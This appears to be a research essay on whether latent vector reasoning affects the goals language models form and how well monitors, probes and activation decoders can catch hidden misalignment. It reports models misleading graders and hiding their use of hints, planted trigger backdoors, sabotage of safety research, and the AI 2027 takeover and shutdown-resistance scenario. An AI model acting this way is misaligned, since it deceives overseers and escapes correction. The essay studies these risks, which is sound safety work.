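Researchers have so far had trouble with reinforcement learning on vectors. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) found that GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, is unstable when applied directly to latent reasoning. One reason is that random exploration can push the vectors into regions the model cannot handle. Another is that several different chains may be correct, and fitting them all at once can do harm. A modified method gave stable gains and produced much shorter chains than the same kind of training does in text.

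*The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested whether a model uses the content of its latent vectors. The researchers taught a chess model to reason in latent steps, then interfered with the vectors both before and after reinforcement learning. They found no evidence in either case that the model relied on the vectors' content. Reinforcement learning seemed to improve the weights without teaching the model to use the vectors as a scratchpad. If that is typical, long reinforcement learning on vectors does not yet have much of the feared effect. But the study tested only one chess model, and the gains in *Latent-GRPO* suggest that better methods may change the result.

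### How much of Roger's case survives

Fabien Roger thinks his reasons for expecting less scheming would partly hold even if readable reasoning stopped playing an important role. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, he says he would be very concerned about a human-level mind produced by optimising something like an untrained recurrent network end to end. He doesn't expect that soon, because optimising behaviour over long time spans this way is hard. He thinks people may find ways to use vectors to reason more efficiently in the next few years, but probably without making the reasoning very inhuman.

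His point that a model learns little from reinforcement learning holds up fairly well. A score of right or wrong gives at most one bit of information per attempt, whether the model reasons in words or vectors, so ten million scored attempts would give at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Feedback from tools and users would add to this, and even a few bits in the wrong place can matter.

Latent reasoning weakens Roger's link between good behaviour in short answers and in long reasoning. A model like Coconut still uses the same weights for both, but its long reasoning runs on inputs that the pretrained model never saw, so good behaviour learned on text may not fully carry over. Roger's argument about human-like intermediate steps is weakened most, because training no longer has to produce steps that resemble anything a person would write. He suggests that changes to the data and rewards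 in latent training might create similar pressure, but he doesn't work out what these changes would be.

### Why unfamiliar concepts could lead to bad goals

Unfamiliar concepts are not necessarily harmful. A model might develop a better idea of what makes a program reliable than any programmer has. Most misbehaviour by current models involves familiar concepts, and Redwood Research attributes it mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning.

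Developers can only test distinctions they have thought of. Suppose a company rewards a model for closing customer complaints. People readily distinguish a customer whose problem is solved from one who has given up, so a careful developer will check for the difference. But if the model's concept of a closed complaint combines features that no one has a name for, it may match the developer's concept in every test and differ from it later. Errors in such goals would be harder to anticipate, but most of these goals would have nothing to do with seizing power, so it would take a further argument to show that they lead to scheming.

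### Carlsmith's counting argument

Carlsmith gives one reason to expect schemers that doesn't depend on human habits of thought. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a model that isn't scheming has to want something quite specific to do well, such as gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, including paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these would give it a reason to do well in training now and gain power later. Far more possible goals therefore lead to scheming than to good performance without scheming.

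Carlsmith puts only moderate weight on this. He points out that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet people build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. He imagines that, among goals that earn high reward, there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for each non-scheming one. If each training step could rule out half the possibilities, 100 extra steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

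By the same calculation, having more concepts makes very little difference. If private concepts doubled the number of scheming goals, training would need one more step. Vector reasoning could matter much more by changing how likely each goal is. Pretraining makes some goals vastly more probable than others, so counting them all equally seems wrong for today's models. Roger acknowledges that moving far from the human prior would bring models closer to the conditions in which counting arguments apply. Hidden steps that take little compute therefore strengthen the counting argument only to the extent that training on them weakens the human prior.

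### What cheap hidden steps do to the speed argument

Carlsmith's main argument on the other side is that a schemer's extra reasoning, such as deciding to play along in training, uses computation. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence, and supposes the decision to play along takes at least ten. That is about 0.1 per cent of the computation, which the model could otherwise spend on the task.

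He compares this with the advantage of a simpler goal, which he puts at no more than about a millionth of the model's weights. The disadvantage looks much larger than the advantage, although he says both could be too small to affect training. He also warns that the estimate may not apply to models with more recurrence, or with a memory that saves them from making the decision again each time.

If the decision still takes ten steps and the model makes it only once per answer, repeated passes quickly shrink the cost:

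```
one pass:       10 / 10,000       =  0.1%
two loops:      10 / 20,000       =  0.05%
1,000 passes:   10 / 10,000,000   =  0.0001%
```

After 1,000 latent passes, the speed penalty is no larger than the benefit Carlsmith compares it with. But the same is true after 1,000 written tokens, since each takes a full pass. Long chains of thought had already made the decision's speed penalty small, and Roger guesses that speed penalties don't matter for R1-Zero.

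Hidden steps matter more for the rest of a schemer's work than for the decision to play along. Carlsmith thinks it would be much harder to tell a real opportunity from a trap, or to sabotage a project while keeping the cover story consistent, than to make that decision. A model that does this work in words risks leaving evidence, and a penalty on long reasoning would count every word. Doing the same work in vectors would avoid both problems and require only computation. Visible reasoning can therefore also indirectly affect which goals form, as long as developers act on what they read.

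### The argument in three cases

A looped model has the same weights at every depth, so any difference in its behaviour between two depths comes from the amount of computation and not from what it learned. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, ran small Ouro models with fewer loops than the developers had trained them for. At half the usual depth, one model kept 89 per cent of its accuracy in maths but helped with harmful requests about five times as often, even though its internal state still distinguished those requests almost as clearly as at full depth.

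Standard safety training did not solve the problem, because it made the shallow model refuse most harmless requests too. When Azizi and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, the model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones at low depth and lost no accuracy at full depth. The failure therefore came from training good behaviour at only one depth, which has little to do with alien concepts. The model also behaved worse with less hidden reasoning, the opposite of what someone who simply fears hidden reasoning would expect.

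*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether Ouro models' written reasoning revealed their use of a hint containing the right answer. When the smaller model was told to conceal the hint, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9 per cent at four loops to 41.8 at eight. The score also fell by 17 points in science and 11 in engineering, but five other tasks showed no such decline. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, was no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Running more loops can thus make it easier for a model to hide something when asked to, but these results do not show that its goals change.

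The reverse case is a model that still writes out its reasoning, but in private jargon that ties it less closely to human thought. The argument applies to this model too, because it depends on what training rewards rather than on the use of vectors. Heavy outcome training could leave such a model further from human concepts than a looped model trained to predict text. Strange language can still go with ordinary vices. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, OpenAI's o3 produced its best-known nonsense while deciding to lie about scientific data. Roger accepts that some ways of writing may suit models without suiting people, but he thinks the effect is weaker and less alarming than others do.

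The closest example of a model with human concepts and a harmful goal is in *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026). Ramjee trained a small GPT-2 on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning in ordinary English, and then replaced the written steps with vectors, as in Coconut. One hidden trigger in the prompt switched the model to the immoral reasoning, and another allowed it to act on that reasoning. With the first trigger alone, 91.7 per cent of its answers were still moral, nearly as many as with no trigger. With both triggers, 87.6 per cent were immoral.

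Every concept in this model came from human stories, and it learned the harmful behaviour from its training examples. Ramjee put the behaviour there on purpose, and the model has only 124 million weights, so the experiment can't show how often anything like it would arise naturally. It does show that vectors can carry a harmful plan made up entirely of human ideas, so keeping the model's concepts human would not have helped.

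### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared the goals that form under written and latent reasoning. Ramjee's experiment comes close, but he did not train a matching model that reasons in text, and he chose the bad behaviour himself. The chess study used reinforcement learning on latent steps, but it tested whether the model relied on its vectors, not what goals it had. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with 2.3 million weights on a task that leaked information about the reward. Her probes of the loops did no better than control probes given only the input, so they revealed nothing about what training had added. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 study by Kuhn and others that compares how well observers can monitor deep recurrent models and ordinary ones, rather than what goals the models form.

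A direct test would give copies of one pretrained model the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with some copies reasoning in words and others in vectors. The reward would have a flaw that lets a model earn it by pursuing different goals, such as counting any program that passes its tests as correct. Because vector models may learn more slowly, researchers should compare copies that earn the same reward rather than copies that have trained for the same time. They would also need many copies of each kind, since two training runs can produce different habits by chance.

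During training, nobody should read the reasoning or act on it. Otherwise the models that reason in writing might turn out better only because someone corrected them. After training, the researchers would put every copy in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behavior, including projects with a wrong test, projects with no tests and projects where cheating would be easy to hide. Judges would see only what each model did, without knowing how it reasoned.

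If vector reasoning loosens the human prior, it should produce unfamiliar goals as well as harmful ones, so counting bad behaviour would not be enough to test for it. People could study a model's behaviour in some situations and predict what it will do in others. If the prior is looser, their predictions should be less accurate for vector models than for models that reason in text, even when both cheat equally often. The gap should grow with more reinforcement learning and shrink when researchers mix prediction of human text into the training. If there is no gap after long training, vector reasoning probably makes goals harder to see without changing which ones form.

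The hardest part would be running the test at a large enough scale. Small models may have only habits and no stable goals to compare, and long reinforcement learning on vectors is still difficult. A null result from a model like GPT-2 would therefore be weak evidence about frontier systems. If a clear difference appeared in a model that can carry out real programming projects, it would be the first direct evidence that the written step affects which goals form.

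## What can be read from the vectors

Nobody has compared the goals that form under written and latent reasoning, but researchers can already search the vectors of existing models for familiar concepts. Yu and colleagues call latent reasoning vectors "machine-native" because their individual numbers do not match anything a person would recognise. The same is true of the vectors inside an ordinary model, but researchers have learned to read some of them because combinations of numbers can match human concepts.

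Finding a concept in a model's vectors shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it or what the model's goal is. The coding agent from the background section, for example, faces a test that expects an invoice total of 119 when the correct total is 120. If a researcher finds "120" in one of the agent's vectors, the researcher can test whether the agent uses that number only by changing the vector and seeing whether the agent then acts differently. Even if it does, the researcher still doesn't know its goal, because an agent whose goal is a working program and one whose goal is to pass the tests could both calculate the correct total.

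### Projecting vectors onto words

The simplest method borrows the model's own last step. To choose a token, a model compares its top vector *h* with a stored vector *u* for each token in its vocabulary:

```
score of a token = u(token) · h
```

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Coconut skips this step while it reasons in vectors, but a researcher can run it and list the words with the highest scores. This is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens.

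In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied it to Coconut and to CODI, a similar design that learns written and latent reasoning side by side. They trained two versions of each, one from GPT-2 and one from a Llama model with 1 billion weights. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves three crosswords and eight sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, three of the latent vectors had 30, 40 and 70 as their top words, in that order. The numbers 3 and 10 ranked high in the vector just before 30, and 5 and 8 ranked high in the one just before 40.

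To check thousands of vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that starts from the answer and looks for each earlier step among the ten highest-scoring words. It found a complete correct solution in 65 per cent of the problems that this model answered correctly, or 93 per cent when it could also take numbers from the question. For the other three models, it found one in 65 to 71 per cent with numbers from the question but only 8 to 17 per cent without them, so their vectors mostly held results rather than the numbers used to calculate them. When the program looked for solutions to five unrelated problems, it found one of them in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases, so the matches are not just a result of searching through many words.

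These models seem to do ordinary school arithmetic in compressed form. However, both were trained on written solutions, which encouraged their vectors to resemble the written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models without this training may be harder to read. We can therefore infer little from their result about the case that worries safety researchers most, in which long reinforcement learning shapes the vectors and scores only the final answer.

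Vocabulary projection also produces a list of words whatever the vector contains. An unfamiliar concept would show up as a muddle of loosely related words, and so would a familiar one stored in a format that the last step cannot decode. In three of the four models, the top ten words typically held at least 90 per cent of the probability, but in the Llama version of CODI it took about 5,000 words to reach the same share. Ten words are therefore a poor summary of that model's vectors, though these figures do not explain why.

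### Words that a model is ready to say

Vocabulary projection works badly in the lower layers of a model, where vectors use a different format from those at the top. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change to a vector *h* in a middle layer would alter the top vectors at the same position and at all later ones. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives a matrix *J* for each layer, which translates *h* into the format of the top layer:

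```
J            =  average of  ∂(top vector, now or later) / ∂h
word scores  =  softmax( U × norm( J h ) )
```

*U* contains the stored vectors for all tokens, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that *h* tends to make the model say, whether next or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but its internal words included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the question nor the answer.

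Only a few such words are strongly active at a time. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of "France", which the model can use internally to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. Some of a model's silent reasoning therefore seems to use concepts that have names.

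This is fairly good evidence that human concepts matter inside a forward pass, but the method starts from the vocabulary, so it was bound to find concepts with names. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which leaves out most of the model's internal features. The readings from roughly the first third of the layers are also mostly noise.

The models in this research are also ordinary transformers, which produce a written token after every pass. Keeping intermediate results close to words is useful in these models because they may soon have to output those results. It would be less useful in a model that fed vectors back for 1,000 steps before writing a short answer, and no one has shown that the lens would work on such a model.

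### Whether the latent steps do the reasoning

Reading a latent vector is of little use if the model can reach its answer without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models need their latent steps by stopping the reasoning after zero to five of the usual six. On two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47 and 98 per cent of their steps before their answers stopped changing. But in maths, the latent models needed at least some of their steps.

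The logic results weaken Hao and colleagues' suggestion that Coconut uses its vectors to search several branches at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that the model might search while it reads the question, or when it has all its vectors available. But the model does not need the vectors to do well, which agrees with the earlier finding that filler tokens work almost as well as the vectors on ProsQA.

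Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained single models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in vectors, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic tests, the latent mode scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering immediately. In maths, it was clearly better than answering immediately in only one of four cases, by 5.9 points, while written reasoning beat the latent mode in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model trained only to reason in vectors may therefore come to rely on them for maths problems it could have learned to solve without them.

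Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four models with 7 or 8 billion weights to use five latent steps, then replaced each model's steps with those it had produced for a different question. They did the same with written steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, before and after the swap.

| Model | Written steps | Latent steps |
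|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 |

The wrong written steps misled the models badly, but the wrong vectors made hardly any difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps are placeholders that do not carry the reasoning. That fairly describes these models on MMLU, but the models had learned latent reasoning from PrOntoQA, one of the two logic tests on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the vectors unnecessary. MMLU also contains many questions that a model can answer from memory.

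The evidence that models use the vectors to reason is stronger in arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed numbers in 460 problems and checked whether the vectors changed to match. For example, if Carmen now needed 12 minutes per crossword, the vector that had shown 30 should show 36. They made three such changes for each step. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could confirm a full chain of steps for 93 per cent of correct answers when they required at least one change per step to work, and for 67 per cent when they required all three. They confirmed far fewer chains for wrong answers, so failing to find one can be a warning that the answer is wrong.

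This test shows that the vectors reflect the problem, but not that the answer depends on them, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that it does. A more direct test of that dependence is to copy vectors from one run into another. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) report in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* that Cywiński and others did this with CODI and showed that its latent steps can store intermediate results. So far, vectors seem to matter most in small sums, where their contents are also easiest to recognise. The chess model from the previous section did not seem to use what was in its vectors, even after reinforcement learning.

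### Probes and a planted behaviour

A probe can detect a concept that has no single word. The researcher collects vectors from two kinds of situation, such as honest and dishonest answers, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart:

```
probability of the first kind = σ( w · h + b )
```

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new examples, the vectors contain information about the difference. But someone has to label the training examples, so people can use a probe to look only for things they have already thought of. If a model formed a goal around an unfamiliar concept, nobody would have examples of it to label.

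Ramjee probed his small Coconut-style model from the previous section. In that model, a first trigger started the immoral reasoning he had planted, and a second let the model act on it. The benchmark has 12,000 social situations, 1,000 of them reserved for the final test. He trained a separate probe for each of the six latent steps, using runs with both triggers and runs with only the second. He then tested whether the probes could distinguish runs with only the first trigger from runs with neither. The model's answers in both kinds of test run were nearly all moral.

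| Latent step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 89.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Ramjee's explanation is that the harmful plan forms in the early steps and fades as the model settles on a harmless answer. He concludes that monitors should focus on the start of the latent reasoning.

A simpler possible explanation is that the probes picked up traces of the first trigger itself, which was present in one group of runs and absent from the other in both training and testing. Those traces would probably be strongest in the first vector and fade after that. Ramjee's design prevents the probes from relying on traces of the second trigger, but not of the first. A similar trigger that had no effect on the model's reasoning would have been a useful control.

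Even if the probes did detect the reasoning, they were detecting a planted behaviour, which is easy to detect. Ramjee knew when it was present and had thousands of clean examples. A goal that formed during training would come with no such labels, and might leave a weaker trace or one spread over many features. So the 89.4 per cent is not an estimate of how often a probe would catch a real case of hidden misalignment.

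Probes had mixed results in the looped-model studies described in the previous section. No published test seems to show that a probe can find a goal that a looped model formed on its own.

### Turning a vector into sentences

Probes answer only the question they were trained on, and vocabulary projection gives isolated words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that produces whole sentences. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. One copy of the model receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild *h* accurately:

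```
h  →  written description  →  rebuilt ĥ

score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean h|²)
```

A score of 0 means the rebuilt vectors are no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means they match the originals exactly. Anthropic explains that the test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description as right or wrong.

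A description can score well without being readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the model, the descriptions were nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, and afterwards penalised descriptions that moved too far from that starting point. Training on the summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

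A decoder trained in this way will write English about any vector, including one that contains nothing a person would recognise. The score offers some protection, because a fluent but irrelevant description would not help rebuild the vector. The two copies could still have hidden a private code in ordinary sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

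A description can score highly without capturing what the model is thinking. An activation depends heavily on the text the model has just read, so describing that text may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. The part the descriptions miss, between 20 and 40 per cent by this measure, could be harmless detail or could include concepts that are hard to put into words.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. They could check claims about a passage against its text, but had no such check for claims about the model's beliefs.

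Researchers can test a description of a model's vectors by editing it and seeing how the model reacts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet about a carrot, the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt both versions as vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the new line followed the edit, often ending in "mouse" or "house". The description therefore captured something that influenced what the model wrote, though not the whole plan.

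Researchers have also used the method to find reasoning that a model did not write down. In a training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although its instructions forbade macros, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. Opus 4.6 never mentioned in its written reasoning that a scenario might be a safety test, but its activation descriptions described the scenario as feeling constructed. Such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

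These results all come from ordinary transformers. A developer could train a similar decoder on the vectors of a Coconut-style model, but the first stage relies on summaries of the text that leads up to each vector, and the fiftieth vector in a chain has no new text before it to summarise. Without those summaries, readable descriptions would be harder to get and to check.

### Catching a model that relies on a hint

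Ferreira and colleagues studied how much an observer loses when the written steps disappear. They compared written reasoning with CODI and with SIM-CoT, a version of CODI that adds a decoder trained to recover each written step from the matching vector. All their models had 1 billion weights. Some questions included a hint, in which a user said what they thought the answer was. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The researchers trained the models further to use hints more often.

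They then tested several monitors, each of which had to detect from a single run whether the model relied on the hint. The scores below give the probability that a monitor rates a random run that relied on the hint above a random run that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They are averages over many versions of each model, calculated from the scores on new datasets and the change from the scores on the original datasets.

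| What the monitor reads | Maths: written | Maths: CODI | Maths: SIM-CoT | Everyday questions: written | Everyday questions: CODI | Everyday questions: SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Latent vectors projected onto words | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Text from SIM-CoT's decoder | – | – | 0.83 | – | – | 0.80 |
| Internal vectors at the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

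In maths, written reasoning helps a monitor detect when a model has relied on a hint, because the reasoning then often contradicts the answer. The model's answer differed from its last calculation in 79 per cent of cases where it relied on the hint, compared with 4 per cent where it didn't. Written reasoning is less revealing for everyday questions, because a model can easily write a plausible argument for whatever answer the hint suggests. The task and the monitor's access to internal vectors mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words.

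The probe in the last row reads the vectors at the answer, not the latent steps, so it can detect that the hint changed the result without showing how the model got there. On a new set of everyday questions, its score fell to 0.74 for CODI and to 0.53, close to guessing, for SIM-CoT. In maths, its score fell by at most 0.05.

SIM-CoT's decoder shows how readable output can mislead. On everyday questions, it turned every latent vector into text with the same pattern, beginning with "People". The decoder had learned to write something that looked like a reasoning step, but the text contained almost no information about the vector.

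Wang and colleagues ran a related test on looped models, reading their written reasoning and not their vectors. As the previous section described, extra loops could make Ouro models harder to monitor when told to hide a hint. The researchers used 865 questions in eight tasks, with four attempts at each. Their score compares how often a monitor notices the hint with how often the hint must have mattered:

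```
share due to the hint = (correct with hint − correct without) / correct with hint
score = share of correct answers flagged / share due to the hint   (at most 1)
```

For instance, if a hint raises accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent, it accounts for half of the correct answers. A monitor that flags 30 per cent of all correct answers then scores 0.6.

The decline with more loops was not significantly linked to changes in accuracy or reasoning length. In one logic puzzle, the model's text mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops, 6 times with six and not at all with eight, although its answer stayed the same. The extra loops may have let the model use the guess without mentioning it, or solve the puzzle without the guess. Researchers would have to examine and change the vectors to find out. Wang and colleagues also tried Huginn, which has far more loops, but it rarely used the hints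 and did not reliably follow instructions to hide them.

### From a readable concept to a goal

Even a correct reading leaves open what the model is trying to achieve. In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers had Opus 4.6 do a sum with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only when it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The word "deception" alone would fit either explanation, and it would also fit a model that was reading a story about deception.

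Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that had been trained to write malicious code. They also found "reward" and "bias" in one trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system. The words match the models' behavior, which the researchers already knew about. In an unfamiliar model, they would have to work out whether "reward" referred to something the model was pursuing, something it was avoiding or just the topic of the conversation.

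Researchers can edit a concept inside a model to help test whether it affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 saw a rule that rewarded even numbers, and it almost always gave an even number when a user then asked for an odd one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the internal description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often, which shows that its belief about the reward affected its choice. But the behaviour depended heavily on the exact prompt, so it is weak evidence for a goal that the model would pursue across varied situations.

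When Gurnee and colleagues removed the internal signs that a model had recognised a test, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour it had not shown before. This result bears more directly on goals, because it shows what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the related concepts from its vectors.

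In ordinary transformers, then, what a model is disposed to say can influence how it reasons silently and what it does. This supports the idea that human language helps shape behaviour even when the model writes nothing down. Researchers could also use the same readings to watch for the change that the human-prior argument predicts, by repeating them at intervals while a model undergoes long reinforcement learning on latent steps. If its vectors became harder to describe in English while its answers kept improving, its concepts might be moving away from human ones, or it might only be storing the old concepts in a new format. Training a new decoder on the changed vectors could help distinguish these possibilities, because it should recover familiar concepts if only the format had changed.

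## What takeover scenarios assume

Experiments have not settled whether vector reasoning changes a model's goals, so anyone who writes a detailed forecast of AI takeover has to assume an answer. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) made vector reasoning a turning point in a month-by-month story of AI systems escaping human control. They tested their ideas in about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. When they published the story in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people in all areas, though their median estimates were later.

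This story is useful because its writers explain their assumptions at length and give it two endings, though it is not evidence about real AI systems. In one ending, the company keeps using models that reason in vectors, and in the other it goes back to models that reason in English. Comparing the endings shows how much the writers think the form of reasoning matters.

### Where vector reasoning enters the story

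A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of models, from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and uses each one to speed up research on the next. In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help the company make two breakthroughs, both used in Agent-3. The first is "neuralese recurrence and memory", which adds vector reasoning to the model's written chain of thought. The second is a better version of iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model uses a lot of computation to solve a problem, is then trained to reach the same result quickly, and repeats the cycle.

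The recurrence works like Coconut, and the scenario reproduces a figure from Hao and colleagues' paper to explain it. The writers say that each vector could hold over 1,000 times more information than a token. They compare an ordinary model to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing notes to follow what is going on.

Agent-3 goes well beyond Coconut by storing vectors in long-term memory banks, some for a single task and others shared by all the agents that a person or company uses. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes a large shared database through which millions of copies can exchange complex thoughts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found no fixed limit on opaque serial depth for this design, because a line of reasoning could continue from one conversation to the next without being put into words.

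With both breakthroughs, Agent-3 becomes a fast and cheap superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. But the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, up from three times with Agent-2. *AI 2027* attributes the modest gain to bottlenecks and diminishing returns from extra coding. It does not estimate how much of the gain comes from vector reasoning and how much from the other breakthrough.

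The effect on oversight is larger. Researchers used to get a good idea of what a model was thinking by reading its chain of thought. Now they have to ask Agent-3 to translate or summarise its own thoughts, or study the vectors with limited tools. By September, Agent-4's vectors are as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's are to people, so OpenBrain cannot rely on Agent-3 to interpret them.

### How the agents' goals go wrong

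In the story, a newly pretrained model is harmless. It can imitate many kinds of author and has roughly the same concepts as people. Further training fixes it in the role of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. It then undergoes "agency training", reinforcement learning on tasks that require long periods of independent work. Kokotajlo describes several ways this training could distort the assistant's character.

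The meaning of a concept can shift during training. If strict honesty lowers a model's scores, training may loosen its concept of honesty until a convenient but misleading phrase no longer counts as a lie. The model may also come to weigh its principles differently and decide that being helpful excuses a lie. A means can also turn into an end. At first the model gathers information and resources because they help it serve its users. Working out that reason every time takes computation, so training gradually removes the step, and the model comes to gather resources for their own sake.

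A model can learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward the right behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always near the top right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it towards the corner. Finding the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward in training, and something about the network made the corner goal easier to learn.

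Agent-3 ends up trying to look good to OpenBrain and is honest only about things that training can check, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training on long, difficult tasks, often in large teams of copies. This leaves it with a jumble of drives, such as writing code that works, gaining knowledge and gaining power. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens constantly in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence, much as human organisations do. It deliberately does poor work on the safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

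None of this depends on vectors. Kokotajlo's supplement considers six kinds of goal that Agent-3 might have:

- the goals in its written instructions
- the goals its developers intended
- a distorted version of either
- high reward
- things that went along with reward in training
- something else, such as a role absorbed from science fiction

The supplement says early on that people cannot understand Agent-3's vectors, but never uses this to argue for or against any of the six. It also says that Agent-3 understands human concepts and intentions at least as well as people do.

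The scenario's main analogies also involve companies and people, whose goals drift even though they do much of their reasoning in ordinary language. One is a company with a humanitarian mission that in practice pursues profit whenever it can find an excuse. Another is an employee who still believes in a cause but has learned not to think about whether the job serves it. The real AI models that the scenario cites as early signs of trouble also reasoned in text, including the OpenAI models that wrote "let's hack".

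In the scenario, the model's shifting concept of honesty comes closest to the worry that training might pull a model's concepts away from human ones. But the shift happens because rewards change the model's weights, and this could happen just as well in a model that writes out all its reasoning. The scenario includes no claim that reasoning in vectors makes the shift happen faster.

### The two endings

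OpenBrain starts to suspect Agent-4 in September 2027. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the model had been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging the work. Probes also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when the task gives no reason for them. But probes produce false alarms, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

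In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick retraining makes the warning signs disappear without fixing the problem, and nobody brings back readable reasoning. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around a single goal, "make the world safe for Agent-4", and gives needlessly confusing explanations when people ask about this research. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and strikes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

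In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory, so half a million copies of Agent-4 can no longer exchange vectors and have to message one another in English. Weaker models check all the messages for lies. Researchers also question isolated copies from different weeks about the same research. The copies cannot agree on a cover story, so they contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Forcing the copies to communicate in words is enough to catch Agent-4, even though OpenBrain cannot read its private reasoning.

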